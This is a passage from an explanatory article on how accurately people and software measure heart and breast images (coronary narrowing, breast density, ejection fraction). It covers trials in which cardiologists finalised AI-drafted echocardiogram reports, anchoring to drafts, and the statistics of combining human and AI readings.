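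One possible reason is the coarse scale. *Factors Predicting 150 and 200 Microgram Adenosine Requirement* describes the rule its operators used. They recorded a narrowing of less than a half as 30% to 40%, about a half as 50%, almost three quarters as 70%, and anything more as 80% to 90%. The scale has no label for a narrowing of 62%, and rounding it up to 70% puts it at the treatment threshold. The neighbouring segment gives operators a reference for judging the narrowing, but the coarse scale loses some of that benefit.

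QCA's formula reduces the effect of measurement error. It calculates the percentage narrowing as 1 − *d*/*D*, where *d* is the narrowest width and *D* the normal one, so at a narrowing of 70%, a 10% error in *d* changes the result by only 3 percentage points. The table shows how each method's result changes when the reader's one measurement is 10% too large.

| Result | Measured input | Correct result | Result with the input 10% too large |
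|---|---|---|---|
| Mitral leak, area of the hole | Radius of the half-sphere | 0.40 cm² | 0.48 cm² |
| Aortic valve area | Diameter of the outflow tract | 1.00 cm² | 1.21 cm² |
| Right ventricle, TAPSE | Distance moved by the ring | 17 mm | 18.7 mm |
| Coronary narrowing | Width at the narrowest point | 70% | 67% |

QCA still requires judgement. A clinician has to choose the image, and *Importance of Visual Estimation of Coronary Artery Stenoses* describes two ways to set the normal width, by averaging the widths before and after the narrowing or by interpolating between them. An artery that is diseased along its whole length has no normal stretch to compare against, which makes the comparison unreliable both by eye and by software.

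In the 2026 study, a program that measured narrowings on CT scans agreed with QCA better than doctors' visual readings of the angiogram did. Since QCA was the reference, this shows that the two computer measurements agree with each other more than either agrees with visual readings. Neither measurement establishes whether a narrowing deprives the heart muscle of blood, and for narrowings of 40% to 69% guidelines recommend a separate test of blood flow. *CathAI* (2023) cites estimates that visual overestimation may contribute to inappropriate bypass surgery in 17% of patients and inappropriate stents in at least 10%.

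### Breast density

On a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, glandular and fibrous tissue looks white and fat looks dark. Women with denser breasts have a higher risk of cancer. Radiologists sort density into four categories using a standard scheme called BI-RADS. *Breast Density Evaluation According to BI-RADS 5th Edition on Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* explains that older software measured the dense area but ignored the breast's thickness, and readers had to outline the tissue themselves. Newer programs estimate the volume of dense tissue at each pixel from how much of the X-ray beam the breast absorbed there, so they depend less on assumptions about shape than any of the heart formulas do.

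*Measuring mammographic density* compared radiologists' grading with software measurements in a Swedish screening trial. Radiologists graded 8,782 examinations, and the software processed 8,433. Different radiologists chose the same category in 80.9% of cases (kappa 0.77). When the researchers divided the continuous scale into four categories, the software's category matched the radiologists' in 57.1% of cases (kappa 0.55). Measured density varied widely within each of the radiologists' categories.

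The study can't show whether the software is wrong or the radiologists share a bias, because neither reading is a reference standard. Kappa also doesn't show whether the radiologists tend to grade higher or lower than the software. Some of the mismatch comes from the cut-offs alone, since moving them would change the agreement without changing any measurement.

Agreement between radiologists and Volpara, a commercial program that measures breast density, varies widely between studies. Van der Waal, den Heeten and colleagues studied 992 examinations from the Dutch screening programme in *Comparing Visually Assessed BI-RADS Breast Density and Automated Volumetric Breast Density Software* (2015). A 2026 systematic review, *Concordance between automated/semi-automated measurement and manual assessment of mammographic breast density*, lists a kappa of 0.80 for that study, although the program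 and radiologists chose the same category in only 65.4% of cases. An ordinary kappa can't be higher than the share of exact matches, so this one must give partial credit for near misses. The review also lists a study of 995 women by Rigaud and colleagues, in which the average kappa was 0.34 and the average match was 56%. Seven radiologists took part, and the kappas ranged from 0.17 to 0.48.

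## What happens when a cardiologist starts from a program's draft?

Studies usually compare a program's finished reading with a human reader's. In a hospital, a cardiologist would more often start from the program's reading. Cardiologists in many laboratories already start from a sonographer's numbers, and a program could supply those numbers instead. The final EF would then depend on how accurate the draft is and how readily the cardiologist changes it.

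### A blinded trial

He and colleagues tested this arrangement on 3,769 echocardiograms recorded at Cedars-Sinai in the summer of 2019. Twenty-five sonographers, with an average of 14 years in practice, traced the ventricles from the stored images. The researchers dropped 274 examinations (7%) because the images were too poor to trace, and randomly assigned the other 3,495 to start from either the sonographer's tracing or a program's. One of ten cardiologists then opened the examination in the hospital's usual reporting software, saw the outline and its EF, moved the outline if it looked wrong, and settled on a final value.

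The program used the design of EchoNet-Dynamic and was trained on 144,184 Stanford videos, none from Cedars-Sinai. To make its drafts look like the sonographers', the researchers had it outline a single heartbeat, though it could measure every beat. They also had it use one view instead of two in about 64% of examinations, as often as the sonographers did. The disguise worked fairly well. Cardiologists guessed the source of the draft correctly in 32% of cases, guessed wrong in 24% and couldn't tell in 43%.

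In the table, the earlier reading is the EF that a cardiologist had reported for the same examination in 2019.

| Measure | Program's draft (1,740) | Sonographer's draft (1,755) |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist changed the EF by more than 5 points | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Cardiologist changed the EF at all | 63.2% | 69.4% |
| Average change from draft to final EF | 2.79 points | 3.77 points |
| Average difference between final EF and earlier reading | 6.29 points | 7.23 points |
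| Final EF more than 5 points from earlier reading | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| Draft and final EF on opposite sides of 35% | 22 (1.3%) | 54 (3.1%) |
| Sonographer's time, median | 0 seconds | 119 seconds |
| Cardiologist's time, median | 54 seconds | 64 seconds |

Every difference favours the program's drafts, and chance is unlikely to explain any of them. The researchers had expected cardiologists to change 5% of the program's drafts and 8% of the sonographers' by more than 5 points. The actual rates were more than three times as high in both groups, so the cardiologists were not simply approving every draft they saw.

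The program had almost no advantage in examinations with poor images. Cardiologists changed its drafts by 4.22 points on average and the sonographers' by 4.27. That subgroup had only 648 examinations, and the data are compatible with a true advantage of 1 point for either the program or the sonographers. It also left out the 274 examinations that no sonographer could trace, where a doctor might most want help.

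Some corrections were also very large, which the averages don't show. He and colleagues report a standard deviation with each average change, and combining the two gives the root-mean-square change, which gives large corrections more weight.

| Image quality | Average change, program | Average change, sonographer | Root-mean-square change, program | Root-mean-square change, sonographer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
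| Good | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| Adequate | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Poor | 4.2 | 4.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| All examinations | 2.8 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 6.4 |

By this measure, the program is barely ahead of the sonographers across all examinations, and it is behind them on poor images. Its drafts were usually closer than a sonographer's to what the cardiologist wanted, but a few were far off. A cardiologist who skims the drafts because most are good would miss those few.

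### How strongly a draft pulls

Anchoring is a reviewer's tendency to stay close to the first value they see. The trial shows it fairly clearly. In the sonographer group, final EFs differed from the draft by 3.77 points on average, but from the earlier reading, which a cardiologist had made without seeing that draft, by 7.23 points. In the program group, the two differences were 2.79 and 6.29 points. He and colleagues attribute the gap to anchoring.

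Cardiologists left 37% of the program's EFs and 31% of the sonographers' unchanged, which is further evidence that the drafts influenced their readings. Two separate readings in this trial typically differed by 9.5 points (root mean square), and with that spread they would match to the whole number only about one time in 25.

The model of a reader who redraws a tracing, from the section on experience and training, gives a rough size for the pull. Let *D* be the draft, *J* the EF that the cardiologist would have given without one, and *k* the share of the gap that the cardiologist closes. The final EF is

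$$F = D + k\,(J - D)$$

Let *P* be the earlier reading. If *D*, *J* and *P* have independent errors of the same size, the variances of the two differences that the trial measured have the ratio

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F-D)}{\mathrm{Var}(F-P)} = \frac{k^2}{1-k+k^2}$$

For the sonographer group, the root-mean-square differences are 6.4 and 9.5 points, which gives *k* = 0.59. The average differences give 0.45. The cardiologists therefore moved roughly halfway from their unaided estimates to the draft. A cardiologist who would have said 48% unaided would settle on about 43% after seeing a draft of 38%.

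This estimate probably overstates the draft's pull somewhat. The cardiologist in 2019 knew the patient's history and may have judged the EF by eye or traced another beat, and these differences would separate the two readings even without anchoring. Part of the pull is also mechanical, because a cardiologist who adjusts the draft's outline keeps its clip, beat and frames, and the choice of these accounts for some of the usual disagreement between readers.

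Accepting a draft is not necessarily a mistake. Cole's readers differed from their own earlier estimates by several points, so a reader given a draft of 52% may have no good reason to prefer 55%. Anchoring does harm when the draft's error is larger than the reader's own uncertainty and the reader corrects only half of that error.

### Correcting a computer-drawn border

An older experiment tested how starting from the same draft affects agreement between readers. In *Computer-assisted determination of left ventricular endocardial borders reduces variability*, five experienced readers and two novices measured the EFs of 59 patients twice, once by tracing the ventricle by hand and once by correcting an outline drawn by Siemens software. The software used a large database of ventricle shapes to fill in the border where the image didn't show one, and readers could drag any part of the line. The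 novices were cardiology trainees with less than two months of echocardiography experience who had never traced a ventricle for an EF.

| Measure | Readers | Tracing by hand | Correcting the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between readers (intraclass correlation) | Novices | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| | Experts | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Error of one reading, different readers | Novices | 12.4 points | 4.4 points |
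| | Experts | 6.0 points | 3.5 points |
| Error of one reading, same reader | Novices | 6.2 points | 2.9 points |
| | Experts | 3.5 points | 2.2 points |
| Limits of agreement with a nuclear scan | Novices | ±16.3 points | ±15.2 points |
| | Experts | ±13.4 points | ±14.0 points |

With the program's outlines, the novices agreed with each other better than the experts did when tracing by hand. But the outlines did not bring the experts' measurements closer to those from the nuclear scan, and they brought the novices' only slightly closer.

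The anchoring model predicts that readers will agree more when they start from the same outline. If each moves a share *k* of the way from the outline to their own judgment, the difference between them shrinks to *k* times its size. The experts' error fell from 6.0 to 3.5 points, or 0.58 of its original size, which is within the range of 0.45 to 0.59 estimated from the Cedars-Sinai trial. The novices' error fell further, to 0.35 of what it was, probably because the outline also kept them from making large mistakes such as misplacing the apex.

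So readers agreed more partly because they were all looking at the same outline, and this would have happened even if the outline had been wrong. The experiment doesn't prove that the outlines left accuracy unchanged, though. The comparison with the nuclear scan seems to use each group's average reading, and averaging had already removed much of the random error that a draft removes. A single reader may have gained more accuracy from the outlines. The evidence on novices is also thin, since it comes from two people and a reproducibility test on ten patients.

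The readers' corrections improved the drafts. The software's EFs, recorded by one investigator without correction, had limits of agreement with the nuclear scan of ±16.9 points, compared with ±14.0 for the EFs the experts had corrected. Most outlines needed some correction, so the software saved little time. Readers averaged 159 seconds to correct an outline, 177 to trace one by hand and 33 to judge EF by eye.

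### What fewer changes can prove

The main result of the Cedars-Sinai trial is that cardiologists changed the program's drafts less often than sonographers' drafts. The cardiologists mostly couldn't tell which kind of draft they had, so trust or distrust of computers can't explain much of the difference. The result shows that the program's drafts were closer to what these cardiologists were willing to sign.

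Cardiologists correct a program's drafts less often when the drafts have the same bias they do, so they may sign a draft that is wrong. If a laboratory overestimates EF by 9 points, as Nabeshima's sonographers did before training, its cardiologists will accept a draft of 50% for a heart with a true EF of 41% and raise a correct draft of 41%.

The 5-point limit also misses a lot of disagreement. If cardiologists move a draft halfway toward their own unaided estimate, they change it by more than 5 points only when the two differ by more than 10. In the example, they would move the correct draft of 41% to about 45%, which the trial would count as not substantially changed. The final EF would be wrong by 4 points, compared with 9 unaided, but the trial's main measure could not capture that improvement.

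Part of the program's advantage may come from drafts that cardiologists did not examine closely. When cardiologists guessed who had made a draft, they changed the program's drafts by only 0.2 to 0.6 points less, on average, than the sonographers'. When they said they couldn't tell, they changed the program's drafts by 1.85 points and the sonographers' by 3.56, a gap of 1.7 points. These cases account for about three quarters of the program's overall lead. Perhaps cardiologists can't tell who made a good draft, or perhaps those who saw no reason to look hard at an outline neither changed it nor formed a view about who made it.

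The same doubt applies to the crossings of the 35% threshold, which the researchers compared only after the trial. Cardiologists moved 22 patients across the threshold when they started from a program's draft and 54 when they started from a sonographer's. Fewer reversals are welcome in a busy laboratory, but the figures don't show which side of the threshold these patients belonged on. If a patient's true EF was 33% but the cardiologist, anchored to a draft above 35%, recorded 37%, that patient would not be counted as a crossing.

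Agreement with the earlier reading is better evidence, because the cardiologist of 2019 had not seen the trial's drafts. Final EFs came about 1 point closer to it when the draft was the program's. If the earlier reading had a typical error of 6.7 points, the figure that follows from treating both readings in the sonographer group as equally good, then final readings had an error of 6.7 points with a sonographer's draft and about 5.4 with the program's:

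$$\sqrt{8.65^2 - 6.7^2} \approx 5.4$$

Here 8.65 is the root-mean-square difference from the earlier reading in the program group. A reading habit specific to Cedars-Sinai is an unlikely explanation, since the program was trained at Stanford and a local habit would have favoured the local sonographers. Cardiologists everywhere may still share a bias, which an MRI of each patient could have revealed but the earlier and final readings cannot.

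In *Five claims about echocardiography AI that will be true by 2030*, David Ouyang (2026), the trial's senior researcher, calls EchoNet-Dynamic the only echocardiography model with prospective, blinded trial data showing better accuracy and a better use of time. The time saving is well supported, although almost all of it is the two minutes saved for the sonographer. The accuracy claim goes somewhat further than the trial, which measured consistency with another cardiologist.

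### A whole report as the draft

An echocardiography report covers the valves, the other chambers and the pressures as well as EF. Ouyang writes that his group could not get laboratories or equipment makers to adopt the EF program, even for free. He argues that one more measurement adds almost nothing to a complete report, while the program costs about as much to install as a whole platform. He also thinks that measurements alone would mislead doctors about the right ventricle and leaking valves, where readers have to weigh several impressions.

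The next trial, AI ECHO INSIGHT, therefore tested a program that drafted the whole report. Ouyang and Keane Lee ran it at Kaiser Permanente Northern California. According to the trial's registration, as reproduced by Syfrah (2025), they planned to enrol 1,200 examinations in three groups. A program, a sonographer or a cardiologist wrote the draft, and a different cardiologist finalised it without knowing its source. The trial excluded patients with known congenital heart disease or an implanted heart pump, as well as stress tests, limited scans and scans taken from the oesophagus.

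The registration does not name the program, but it was probably EchoPrime, which builds its answers from the reports of similar earlier patients. Kaiser Permanente's *Researchers build largest-ever AI model to interpret echocardiograms* announced that a trial of EchoPrime for preliminary readings was under way in Northern California, and the place, investigator and task all match those in the registration.

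The researchers presented the results at the American Heart Association's meeting in Chicago in November 2026. O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster* that cardiologists made substantial changes to 50.6% of the program's drafts and 49.7% of the human ones. That met the trial's standard for showing that the program was no worse than people. Buzby (2026) adds in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* that the cardiologists who finalised the reports could not tell the program's drafts from human ones.

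Changing half of all drafts sounds alarming, but the definition of a substantial change was strict. The researchers looked at 15 items, and according to Rigved Tadwalkar, a cardiologist in Santa Monica who was not involved, a difference of a single grade in one leaking valve was enough. If each item had the same independent chance of a change, a chance of only 4.5% would be enough to alter half the reports:

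$$1 - (1 - 0.045)^{15} \approx 0.50$$

The registration also lists a stricter secondary test that counts a change in valve disease only when the grade moves by two steps, which would separate real disagreements from borderline ones.

A near tie on such a coarse measure does not rule out sizeable differences. With the planned 400 examinations in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 6 percentage points. The program's drafts could therefore have needed changes anywhere from 5 points less often to 7 points more often than the human drafts.

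The human figure also combines drafts by sonographers and cardiologists. Tadwalkar told the health website Medical News Today that the program did about as well as sonographers but not as well as cardiologists when the researchers compared them separately. With groups of equal size, the two human rates have to average 49.7%, so if cardiologists' drafts had needed changes 45% of the time, for example, sonographers' drafts would have needed them about 54% of the time. Tadwalkar considers the sonographer the relevant comparison, since a sonographer writes the draft in most clinics. A hospital where a second cardiologist or a trainee prepares the reports would have to look at the comparison with cardiologists instead.

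The kind of error in a draft matters more than the number of errors. The program was better at assessing the heart's pumping function than aortic stenosis or the pressures on the right side of the heart. This may be because the latter two depend largely on blood speeds measured with Doppler rather than on the motion of the heart's walls. Tadwalkar notes that underestimating the narrowing of an aortic valve can delay a referral for valve replacement, whereas a one-grade change in a mild leak seldom matters. Both count equally in the headline percentages.

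Anchoring makes this weakness more serious. A cardiologist who reads the program's "moderate" before looking at the valve has to overcome that grade to write "severe". The trial counted only the corrections that cardiologists made, so it can't show how often they missed one. All three groups started from a draft, including the group registered as "cardiologist-only", where a second cardiologist finalised the first one's report. Adding a group that started without a draft would have allowed a direct measurement of anchoring.

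The final reports also agreed more closely with the historical ones when the program wrote the draft, as they did at Cedars-Sinai. Tadwalkar questions whether the historical reading was right. The researchers registered a further comparison with a consensus of the finalised reports. That is a better standard than one old report, but every reading in the consensus started from a draft.

### Whose time the draft saves

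The most quoted result of AI ECHO INSIGHT is that cardiologists needed 4.6 minutes to finalise a program's draft, compared with 8.5 minutes without it. Tadwalkar calls that comparison a little misleading, because 8.5 minutes is the estimated time for writing a report from scratch, and many cardiologists start with a sonographer's fairly complete draft. Finalising a sonographer's draft took an average of 282 seconds, compared with 274 seconds for the program's.

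The difference of 8 seconds, about 3%, equals the average saving for cardiologists in the Cedars-Sinai trial, where they assessed only the EF. In both trials, then, a cardiologist who already gets drafts from sonographers would save almost no time by switching to a program. The program saves time for whoever would otherwise write the draft. At Cedars-Sinai, that saving was a median of 119 seconds of a sonographer's time per examination, or about 40 minutes over 20 examinations. A cardiologist who works without sonographers' drafts would save nearly 4 minutes per report.

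*AI Makes Echocardiography Faster, More Accessible* describes a Japanese study of Us2.ai, the program that the Glasgow researchers tested on handheld scans. The Japanese researchers presented their study at the American Heart Association's 2024 meeting. The American Heart Association (2024) summarised the session's result as better echocardiogram performance with less fatigue for the sonographers.

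The two American trials used stored examinations, so they don't show what sonographers would do with the time a program saves. A sonographer who traces the ventricle during the scan may notice a foreshortened view and record it again while the patient is still on the table. The sonographers at Cedars-Sinai were tracing images that were several years old, often from a colleague's scan, and He and colleagues concede that this could have biased the comparison. It may have made the human drafts worse than they would be in daily work.

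Cardiologists would also no longer be blinded in routine use. They would know that a program wrote the draft, and they would know its track record. Karishma Patwa, a New York cardiologist who also spoke to Medical News Today, warns against overconfidence and wants a full, independent review of every report, whether or not a program drafted it. A cardiologist who did this properly for every examination would lose much of the time the draft had saved.

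## When does combining two readings beat the better one?

If a cardiologist reviewed every scan without seeing the program's draft, the laboratory would have two separate readings of each heart. It could average them, give each scan to whichever reader is more likely to get it right, or have one reader check the other and ask for a third opinion when they disagree. Most laboratories instead have one reader correct the other's draft. Whether any of these methods beats the better reader alone depends largely on how similar the two readers' errors are.

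### The averaging rule

Suppose two readers' estimates of the same heart are off by *e*₁ and *e*₂ points. Their average is then off by (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/2. Let each reader's errors have a standard deviation *s*, and let *r* be the correlation between the two readers' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the average's error is

$$\frac{s^2 + s^2 + 2rs^2}{4} = s^2\,\frac{1+r}{2}$$

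and its standard deviation is *s*√((1 + *r*)/2). Averaging cuts the error by 29% if the errors are unrelated, by 13% at a correlation of 0.5 and by only 5% at 0.8. Two equally good readers always gain something unless their errors are identical.

In the study by Cole's group, readers who estimated EF by eye had a spread of 8.3 points. Each reader's consistent departures from the group would alone produce a spread of 6.3 points. Two estimates of a clip by the same reader share those departures, so their errors have a correlation of 6.3²/8.3², or about 0.58. Averaging the two cuts the spread to about 7.4 points, while averaging one estimate each from two independent readers cuts it to 8.3/√2, or about 5.9. Even if one person could read a clip a hundred times without remembering it, the average would still have a spread of about 6.3, which is larger than the spread from averaging two independent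 readers.

These figures describe the spread around the average of all readers, which may itself be wrong. If that average is typically 5 points from the true EF, a single reader is off by 9.7 points and the average of two readers by 7.7. Averaging then reduces the error by 20% instead of 29%, because the two readers share part of their error.

In the training study by Thavendiranathan and colleagues, each participant estimated the EF separately. Combining a physician's estimate with a sonographer's made the result 25% more precise than individual readings. If that figure refers to the spread, it corresponds to an error correlation of 0.125, so the two professions' errors were nearly unrelated. The gain is slightly below the 29% expected from completely unrelated errors, and the difference may be due to chance.

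### A weaker partner

When the readers are not equally good, the better one should count for more. Let *a* be the better reader's error and *b* the worse one's, and give the worse reading a weight *w* and the better one 1 − *w*. The variance of the combined error is

$$w^2b^2 + (1-w)^2a^2 + 2w(1-w)\,r\,ab$$

At *w* = 0, where only the better reading counts, the slope of this expression is 2*a*(*rb* − *a*). Giving the weaker reading a little weight therefore reduces the error only if *r* is less than *a*/*b*. For example, combining a reading that has a 6-point error with one that has a 12-point error helps only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.5.

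Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, trace the formula for the best weight to a 1969 analysis of forecasts by Bates and Granger. Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, explains how particle physicists use the same formula to combine measurements from different experiments. When *r* is above *a*/*b*, the best weight for the weaker reading is negative. The two readers then tend to err in the same direction, with the weaker one further off, so the best estimate lies beyond the better reading, on the side away from the weaker one. Negative weights are hard to use well because the best weights change a lot when the estimates of *a*, *b* and *r* are slightly off. Radchenko and colleagues note that forecasters often do better by setting negative weights to zero.

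Averaging two readings equally can give a less accurate result than using the better one alone. The table uses the errors of the experts (6.0 points) and novices (12.4 points) who traced ventricles by hand in the Siemens study, and the 3-point error of the illustrative program from the section on training.

| Pair | Better reading alone | Plain average, unrelated errors | Best weights, unrelated errors | Best weights, correlation 0.3 |
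|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers, 6 points each | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Expert (6.0) and novice (12.4) | 6.0 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Program (3) and reader (6) | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

When a program is twice as accurate as the reader and their errors are independent, averaging their EFs equally gives a larger error than using the program's EF alone. The best weighting gives the program's EF 80% and reduces the error slightly, but a modest correlation between their errors removes most of that gain. If a program's drafts were really that accurate, correcting them halfway toward the reader's own EF, as the Cedars-Sinai cardiologists did, would lose some of that accuracy.

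### Errors that differ

Combining a person's reading with a program's should work well if their errors are less correlated than two people's. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured this by having people and image-recognition networks label 4,800 photographs, many of them degraded with noise. The correlation between a person's and a network's scores was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. If EF errors had the same correlations, averaging a cardiologist's reading with that of an equally accurate program would cut the error by 16%, compared with 8% for averaging two cardiologists' readings. However, a person paired with the least accurate network did not always beat two people, so low correlation doesn't always make up for lower accuracy.

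A team led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development compared over 40,000 diagnoses by doctors and five language models for more than 2,100 cases. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups of doctors and models together were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. When the models failed, a doctor often knew the answer. The cases were text, so the study doesn't show whether this holds for images.

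For EF, there are reasons to expect a higher correlation between the errors in the two readings. A program trained on cardiologists' readings also learns the errors they share, and a side wall lost in shadow can mislead the program and the cardiologist in the same direction. Measuring the correlation requires the true EF or a good substitute, such as MRI, in addition to the two readings.

This matters when a hospital adopts a program it has not tested on its own patients. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analysed what a person can safely do with advice of unknown quality. If errors in the advice are unrelated to the person's own errors or tend to go in the opposite direction, a person who knows only that the advice is at least somewhat informative is certain to gain by giving it a small weight. If the errors tend to go in the same direction,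 a gain is certain only when the advice is good enough and the person's own readings are poor enough. Byun and Wilder compared people's and language models' predictions of world events and social science results, and found that their errors were positively correlated. Prompting the models to look for what others might have missed lowered the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

### Readings made separately

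Seeing a draft biases a reviewer toward it, so two readings are independent only if each reader finishes before seeing the other's. Cole and colleagues recommend that the members of any panel used as a reference standard be "mutually blinded", so that each adds independent information.

People also tend to treat advice as more independent than it is. If a cardiologist and a program both call a heart weak because of the same blurred wall, their agreement feels like confirmation but adds little. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models someone who makes this mistake, called correlation neglect. In the model, a weak program makes the person's judgments worse because they give its advice too much weight, while a very strong program does better without the person. The pair is more accurate than either alone only when the program's accuracy lies between these extremes, and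 this range shrinks as their information overlaps more.

To limit the extra work, a laboratory could keep the readings separate for only a sample of scans and use that sample to estimate how often the two readers disagree.

### Knowing who is right on which case

An alternative to averaging is to choose, for each scan, the reading that is more likely to be right. This is difficult for a number such as EF. Suppose two equally good readers have unrelated errors with a spread of 8.3 points. Picking one at random leaves the error at 8.3. Always picking the reading closer to the true value would reduce it to 8.3 × √(1 − 2/π), or about 5.0, only slightly better than the 5.9 from averaging. To match the average, the chooser would have to pick the closer reading about 89% of the time, assuming that wrong choices are equally likely whether the two readings are close together or far apart.

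Neither Cole's readers nor the programs could reliably detect their own errors, so choosing the more confident reading is a poor way to estimate EF, unless one reader clearly does better on a recognisable group of patients, as experts probably do on infants' hearts.

For yes-or-no questions, choosing one reader's answer makes more sense than averaging, because the average of two opposite answers is useless. Choosing helps only if the readers' errors differ enough. According to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), two readers who are each right 80% of the time can gain by relying on confidence only if their error correlation is below 0.8. The limit is lower for more accurate readers.

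*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, programs alone and the two together. On average, people with a program did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' averages. The second comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because experimenters can see afterwards which of the two did better, and a user may not know this beforehand.

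Combining people with the program beat either alone when people were the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the program alone when the program was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice. In one set of experiments they cite, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the program 73%, and the two together 90%. For spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the program 73%, and the two together 69%.

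The programs in these experiments are now old. As programs improve, they will beat people at more tasks, and if the pattern holds, more combinations will do worse than the program alone. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the losses are weak evidence about how well statistical averaging works.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out the exact condition under which a person and a program answering yes-or-no questions do better together than either does alone. If the pair keeps every answer the two agree on, any gain must come from their disagreements. The pair then beats both members only if it settles those disagreements correctly more often than it would by always siding with the better one.

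They tested this on seven medical studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the program's answer and then made a final decision. Some of the programs were simulated. The last two columns of the table come from their published counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Program alone | Clinicians with program | Disagreements in which the better party was right | Disagreements settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
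| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 56% | 49% |
| Electrocardiograms | 59% | 70% | 66% | 68% | 55% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 68% | 52% |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 57% | 56% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 55% | 58% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 58% | 69% |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 52% | 86% |

Only the last three combinations did better than both the clinicians and the program alone. They were also the only ones that settled more disagreements correctly than always following the better of the two would have. In all three, the clinicians were at least slightly better than the program.

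In the other four studies, the clinicians seem to have trusted the program too little. By Campagner and colleagues' counts, they kept their own first answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements. When the program was right and they were wrong, they switched in only 16% of cases for the knee scans and at most 41% for the others. Campagner and colleagues instead call these four studies a "dominance trap", in which a strong program discourages people from correcting it.

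Clinicians could learn when to trust a program if they found out afterwards whether they or the program had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had given participants the correct answers during the task. With this feedback, people and programs together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (−0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger when the program also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No study had varied the feedback deliberately, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Cardiologists seldom learn the MRI result for the hearts they read, so their daily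 work more closely resembles the studies without feedback.

### Sharing out the reading

A program can also flag the scans that need a person's attention. For this, it must reliably separate easy cases from doubtful ones, but it doesn't have to read scans better than the expert.

The largest test of this approach is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, a program scored each mammogram for cancer risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial combined sorting with a form of second reading.

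| Measure | With the program | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists had 44% less reading to do when a program replaced part of the second expert's reading. This is a strong result because the remaining readers still found more cancers.

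The higher sensitivity needs careful interpretation, though. Lund University reports 82 interval cancers with the program and 93 without it. Together with the sensitivities, these numbers imply that screening found about 338 cancers with the program and 262 without it. The program therefore found about 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found in a later round, or never. Finding them earlier may help many of these women, but some may be treated for a cancer that would not have harmed them.

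The trial had no group in which the program worked alone, so it can't show whether the combination beat the program. It also can't separate the effects of the sorting and the marks on the images. Still, its two-year follow-up is unusual. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most of them reported benefits from people and programs working together, but they usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

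Scans can be sorted by how far a program's EF reading is from a treatment threshold, without relying on the program to predict its own error. Suppose the threshold is 40% and the program has no bias and an error of 6 points. If all true EFs were equally common, a reading of 45% would leave about a 20% chance that the true EF is 40% or less, while a reading of 60% would leave less than one chance in a thousand. Cardiologists could then concentrate on the readings near or below the threshold. A program that reads high would need a correction first, because otherwise it would place some patients with a low EF in the group that cardiologists don't check.

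Kane, Borgeson and colleagues, in *Smarter FoCUS*, tested a similar arrangement with people who had no clinical or imaging experience. Hodson (2026), in *Peer-Reviewed Study*, identifies them as students and reports the announcement by UltraSight, the maker of the guidance software. After four hours of training, the students scanned 496 adults with a handheld device, following the software's instructions for moving the probe. Another program then checked the scans for an EF below 40%. Experts reviewed only the scans that this program classified as abnormal or couldn't read, which were 15.1% of cases, or about 75 patients.

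Measured against a full echocardiogram, the two steps together had a sensitivity of 96.2% and a specificity of 95.4%. These percentages are consistent with detecting 25 of 26 patients with weak hearts and raising 21 false alarms among 457 others. With so few weak hearts, the true sensitivity could be as low as about 80%. In a second group of 344 patients, the sensitivity was 100% and the specificity was 99.4%.

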